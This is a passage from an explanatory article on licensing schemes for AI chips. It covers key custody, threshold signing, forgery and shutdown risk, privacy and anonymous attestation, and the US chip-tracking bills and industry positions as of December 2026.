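4. The authorizer either clears the chip or revokes its identity. If it revokes the identity without proof that the owner cheated, the manufacturer supplies a replacement and takes back the old chip.

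An inspector cannot prove that a key has no copy, because some ways of extracting a key may leave no mark. After a confirmed conflict, replacing the chip is therefore safer than clearing it for further use, even if the owner seems honest. The owner could keep a few registered spares with licenses already loaded, so a training run can continue while the chip is replaced. Making the manufacturer pay for replacements would give it a reason to protect the keys better, but owners who had copied their own keys might get new chips at its expense.

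## Who holds the root keys and who can revoke a chip

An appeal is worth little if the party that revoked the chip also decides the appeal. The same problem runs through the whole scheme, because whoever holds one of its main signing keys can favor its own machines without stealing anything:

| Key | How the holder could exempt its own chips | How the holder could shut down a rival's chips |
|---|---|---|
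| Certificate authority's key | Certify emulators that report light use in place of busy chips | Revoke their certificates, or refuse to certify new chips |
| License key | Sign licenses with enormous allowances | Refuse to renew their licenses |
| Firmware signing key | Sign firmware that skips the license check | Release an update that rejects valid licenses |

Nvidia already certifies its chips, signs their firmware, publishes the reference values for checking that firmware and runs the service that reports revocations. If it also signed the licenses, it could decide which data centers kept working. It might refuse a license for profit, since some of its largest customers design competing chips, or because its government ordered it to.

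### Why a quorum for licenses is not enough

Petrie's suggestion that several parties sign each license would stop any one of them from issuing licenses alone. But it protects only the license key. Suppose any three of five independent organizations can sign licenses, while the manufacturer alone still certifies chips and signs firmware. If the manufacturer wants to train a secret model on 10,000 of its own chips, it has three ways around the quorum:

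- It can load firmware that doesn't check for a license.
- It can replace the quorum's public key in the firmware with one of its own and sign the licenses itself.
- It can certify 10,000 keys that exist only on a laptop. If licenses contain nonces but no device IDs, the laptop can request licenses with the secret chips' nonces, and the quorum will sign them.

Firmware measurements would expose the first two tricks, but only to someone with a list of approved hashes that is independent of the manufacturer. If the manufacturer writes the list, it can add the hash of its altered firmware.

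The quorum therefore also needs a say in firmware and certificates. The chip's permanent startup code could require two signatures on all firmware, one from the manufacturer and one from the quorum. To make its firmware signature meaningful, the quorum would have to employ engineers who can read the source code and confirm that it produces the exact file being signed. The authorizer could also reject any device certificate that a second organization hasn't countersigned.

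Requiring the quorum to approve firmware would slow down repairs, since a fix for a leaking key might wait days for approval. The quorum could promise to review urgent fixes within 48 hours. If the manufacturer could release urgent fixes alone, it could release any firmware without approval by labeling it urgent.

Petrie's security blocks have the license public key built into the circuit, so new firmware cannot replace the key or remove the check. The manufacturer could still alter the circuit in chips it makes for itself, which is a reason to have outsiders inspect the design and the masks.

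### How threshold signing works

In threshold signing, several holders each have a share of one private key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. The usual method is based on a way of splitting secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes at least three points to determine a parabola.

Here is a 3-of-5 example with tiny numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The private key is *x* = 11. Two random numbers, 4 and 7, complete the parabola:

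*f*(*u*) = 11 + 4*u* + 7*u*<sup>2</sup> (mod 17)

Each holder gets the value at one point:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Holders 1, 3 and 4 can recover the key by multiplying their shares by 2, −2 and 1 and adding the results:

2 × 5 − 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 11

These multipliers depend only on which holders take part. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one parabola passes through both their points. A real key has about 256 bits, so nobody can guess it.

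Rebuilding the key would give it to whoever did the sum. Threshold signing avoids this by combining partial signatures. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes

*z* = *q* + *ex*

where *q* is a secret number used once and *e* is a number computed partly from the message. The holders also split *q* into shares. Each holder *i* then computes *z<sub>i</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>* + *ex<sub>i</sub>* from its own shares, and the same multipliers give

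2*z*<sub>1</sub> − 2*z*<sub>3</sub> + *z*<sub>4</sub> = *q* + *ex* = *z*

The result is a complete signature, although no computer ever held the whole key. The holders can also create the key jointly, so nobody has the whole key, even at the start. Practical protocols add defenses against a holder who sends false values. The chip checks one ordinary signature against one public key, so it needs no extra circuits.

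### The chance of forgery and of a shutdown

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of compromising any given holder. With a single holder, the chance of forged licenses is also 5%. With 3-of-5 signing and independent holders, the attacker has to succeed against at least three:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, or 43 times less.

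Absent holders cause the opposite problem. With 3-of-5 signing, two holders can be missing and licenses continue, but three absent holders block every license. In general, if *k* of *n* holders must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 absences stop everything. The table also assumes a 5% chance that any given holder is unavailable when the authorizer needs it:

| Signatures needed | Chance of forgery | Absent holders that block all licenses | Chance of a blockage |
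|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

These figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose all five holders use the same model of security module, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that opens all of them. The chance of forgery rises to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 1.1%

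or nearly ten times the original figure. If three of the holders are companies in one country, its government may be able to order all three to sign, and the other two cannot prevent it. Holders should therefore use different equipment, employ different staff and answer to different governments.

The risk also grows over time if the shares never change, because a thief can steal one this year and another two years later. Over five years, each holder's chance of being compromised rises to 23%, and the chance that at least three lose their shares rises to 8%. Holders can prevent this slow collection by refreshing their shares every year. They add a random parabola whose value at zero is 0, which changes every share but leaves the private key the same. The thief then needs three shares from the same year, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%. This works only if the holders delete their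 old shares, because three from the same year still reveal the key.

The signing threshold also determines which key holders can coerce the others. Suppose the holders are five states, three of them allies. Under 3-of-5 signing, the allies can license their own chips without limit and refuse licenses to the other two states. Under 4-of-5, the allies need a signature from at least one outside state, so the two outside states can together stop the allies' chips by refusing to sign. Rivals may accept a veto for each side if a shutdown would hurt both, but it would be a strange arrangement for a commercial licensing service.

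Refusing to sign is a form of revocation, whatever the threshold. The holders could agree to publish every refusal with a reason and to give each owner four weekly licenses in reserve. The reserve would give a wrongly blocked owner about a month to go to court, but it would also let a cheating owner keep computing for that month.

### Backups and separate keys for separate batches

With 3-of-5 signing, the scheme survives the permanent loss of any two shares. If three are lost, nobody can sign another license. If each share has a 5% chance of permanent loss, the chance of losing three or more is again 0.12%, which is high for an event that could permanently stop a million chips.

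If every holder keeps a backup in a second place, and losses are independent, the chance of losing the key falls to about one in 6 million. But a thief then has two places to attack for each share. If the chance of theft is 5% at each place, the thief has a 9.75% chance of obtaining a given share, and the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to 0.8%. Encrypting each backup and keeping its password somewhere else reduces that risk, but a holder who loses the password can't use the backup.

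Using different license keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie also proposes, limits how many chips one stolen key can unlock. It helps much less if the same five holders keep their shares of every batch key on the same five machines, because a thief who breaks into three of those machines gets every key. Each batch needs at least some separate machines and staff.

The authorizer also has to decide which chips go into which batch. If each batch went to one customer, the holders of that batch's key could shut down that customer alone. Mixing customers in every batch makes a targeted shutdown harder to disguise, because the holders would have to refuse particular chips in many batches. Building the key into the circuit complicates batching, since every chip made from the same masks has the same key. To give each batch its own key, the manufacturer would have to change a mask for each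 batch or build in several public keys and select one with fuses.

### The privacy objection

A permanent identity also lets people track a chip, and through it the chip's owner. In January 1999, Intel announced that its Pentium III processors would have a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would make online commerce safer and help companies keep track of their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott because different websites could use the number to recognize the same person. Intel offered a program to switch the number off and then left it out of later processors.

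The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypted telephones, caused a bigger dispute. Each chip had a unique number and a unique key, and two federal agencies would each keep half of the key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls. This was a 2-of-2 threshold scheme, but both holders belonged to the same government, so splitting the key did not reassure people who distrusted that government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could evade the scheme. The data field that identified the chip to investigators had only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could find, in about 65,000 tries, a false field that passed the check. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

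A compute license key is less intrusive, because the authorizer can use it to sign but not to decrypt. But usage reports would still show when a company starts a large training run and how many chips it uses, which competitors would like to know. The objection is stronger for personal computers. Tom's Hardware reports that the sponsors' language on location checks would cover some high-end consumer graphics cards, so the tracked device could be in someone's home.

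### Anonymous attestation and its cost

Cryptographers have a partial answer, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004 as *Direct Anonymous Attestation*. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for security chips in personal computers. The chip proves that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is:

1. The chip picks a secret number *f*, and an issuer certifies it without learning it.
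2. When a verifier asks for a signature, the chip proves that it has a certified secret without showing the secret or the certificate.
3. The chip adds a pseudonym, *N* = *B<sup>f</sup>*, where *B* is a number computed from a label, such as the verifier's name or the date.

A chip always gives the same pseudonym for the same label, but its pseudonyms for two different labels look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know *f*.

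The label therefore controls how much the authorizer can learn, and also how well it can find copied keys:

| Label | What the authorizer can connect | What an owner can do with a copied key |
|---|---|---|
| New for every request | Nothing | Collect any number of licenses |
| New every week | One chip's requests within that week | Share one chip's weekly allowance among the copies |
| Permanent | All of one chip's requests | The same, but conflicting counters or tokens can also expose the copies |

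If the label changed with every request, one copied key could license all 29,000 smuggled chips in the earlier example. Changing the label weekly restores the limit on each identity's work. But the authorizer still can't follow a counter from one week to the next, compare a chip's reports with its owner's declarations, or tell an inspector which chip to examine. It also can't use a device ID to tie the license to one chip, because the ID would reveal which chip it is.

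Revocation becomes harder too. If the authorizer finds the stolen secret *f* published online, it can compute the matching pseudonym for any label and reject that pseudonym. But an owner who copies a key for private use never publishes it, so the authorizer cannot revoke the key this way.

The authorizer probably has to know each data center chip's permanent identity, but nobody else needs to. The chip could sign with its identity key for the authorizer and use anonymous attestation for cloud customers, websites and anyone else who only needs to know that the chip is genuine.

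### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require checks on chips' locations but would not create a licensing authority. Senator Tom Cotton and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Senate and House versions in May 2025. According to Reuters, Huizenga argued that the United States needed safeguards to stop buyers from evading export controls. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, said the technical tools already existed.

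The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said it would strengthen protections for US industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections, so the department could meet the requirement without per-chip keys. Rehman objects that the inspections need not be random or unannounced, which would give owners time to move chips.

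Infobae notes that the bill would let authorities locate diverted chips but not disable them. The bill therefore avoids the shutdown power of a licensing scheme but lacks most of the enforcement such a scheme would provide.

### The positions of industry and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Transformer reports that the association and other trade groups asked in a separate letter for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. Transformer also describes the commercial objection that foreign governments might avoid American chips if they distrust the tracking. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds that Nvidia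 itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100s.

Nvidia's position has shifted. In 2025 it told congressional staff that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool, according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). That August, it publicly rejected kill switches and back doors as a gift to hackers, Tom's Hardware reported. Foster, however, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that of course they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

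In November 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for some overseas cloud providers. It also signaled that it might support government limits on exports, which The Standard called "a notable shift". CBS News reports that Nvidia backs legislation to give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to chips. None of these measures involves disabling a chip remotely, so Nvidia can adopt them while still opposing kill switches.

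Nvidia's new role makes its internal controls more important. Its compliance chief will report to the board and to chief executive Jensen Huang, and its security chief will report to Huang. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* describes doubts about whether this arrangement is independent enough. An authorizer that relied on Nvidia's certificates would have similar doubts about who inside the company could order a signature.

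In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips and, citing unnamed American experts, said the company already had mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Their statement also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia firmly denies the regulators' suggestion that location features could serve as back doors, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

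The regulators' allegation about existing chips remains unproven, but a licensing scheme run from Washington would openly create the power they describe. Giving a Chinese organization a share of the license key would reduce that power only if the threshold required its signature. The regulators would also want to examine the chips, because the factory could have built something different from the published design.

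### Where the bills stand in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed attaching three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who say that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

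| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defense bill, not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defense bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the defense bill, not yet law |
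| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of overseas chips | Proposed separately, not among the three cleared |
| Foster's licensing bill | Make advanced chips check for a license before operating | Planned for 2027, not yet introduced |

Foster described his licensing plan to MIT Technology Review for its 12 November 2026 article *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. According to Newsroom America's summary, operating an advanced GPU would require a license, which the system would verify before the chip could connect.

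Foster had raised the idea before the article appeared. While preparing his 2025 bill, he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to stop chips from starting up without a proper license under export controls. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) also proposed time-limited licenses and international cooperation on licensing GPUs. The bill now before Congress covers only the tracking half of his original plan. To add the licensing half, Foster would have to settle who signs the licenses, whether they expire after a set time or amount of work, and who can overrule a refusal to renew one.
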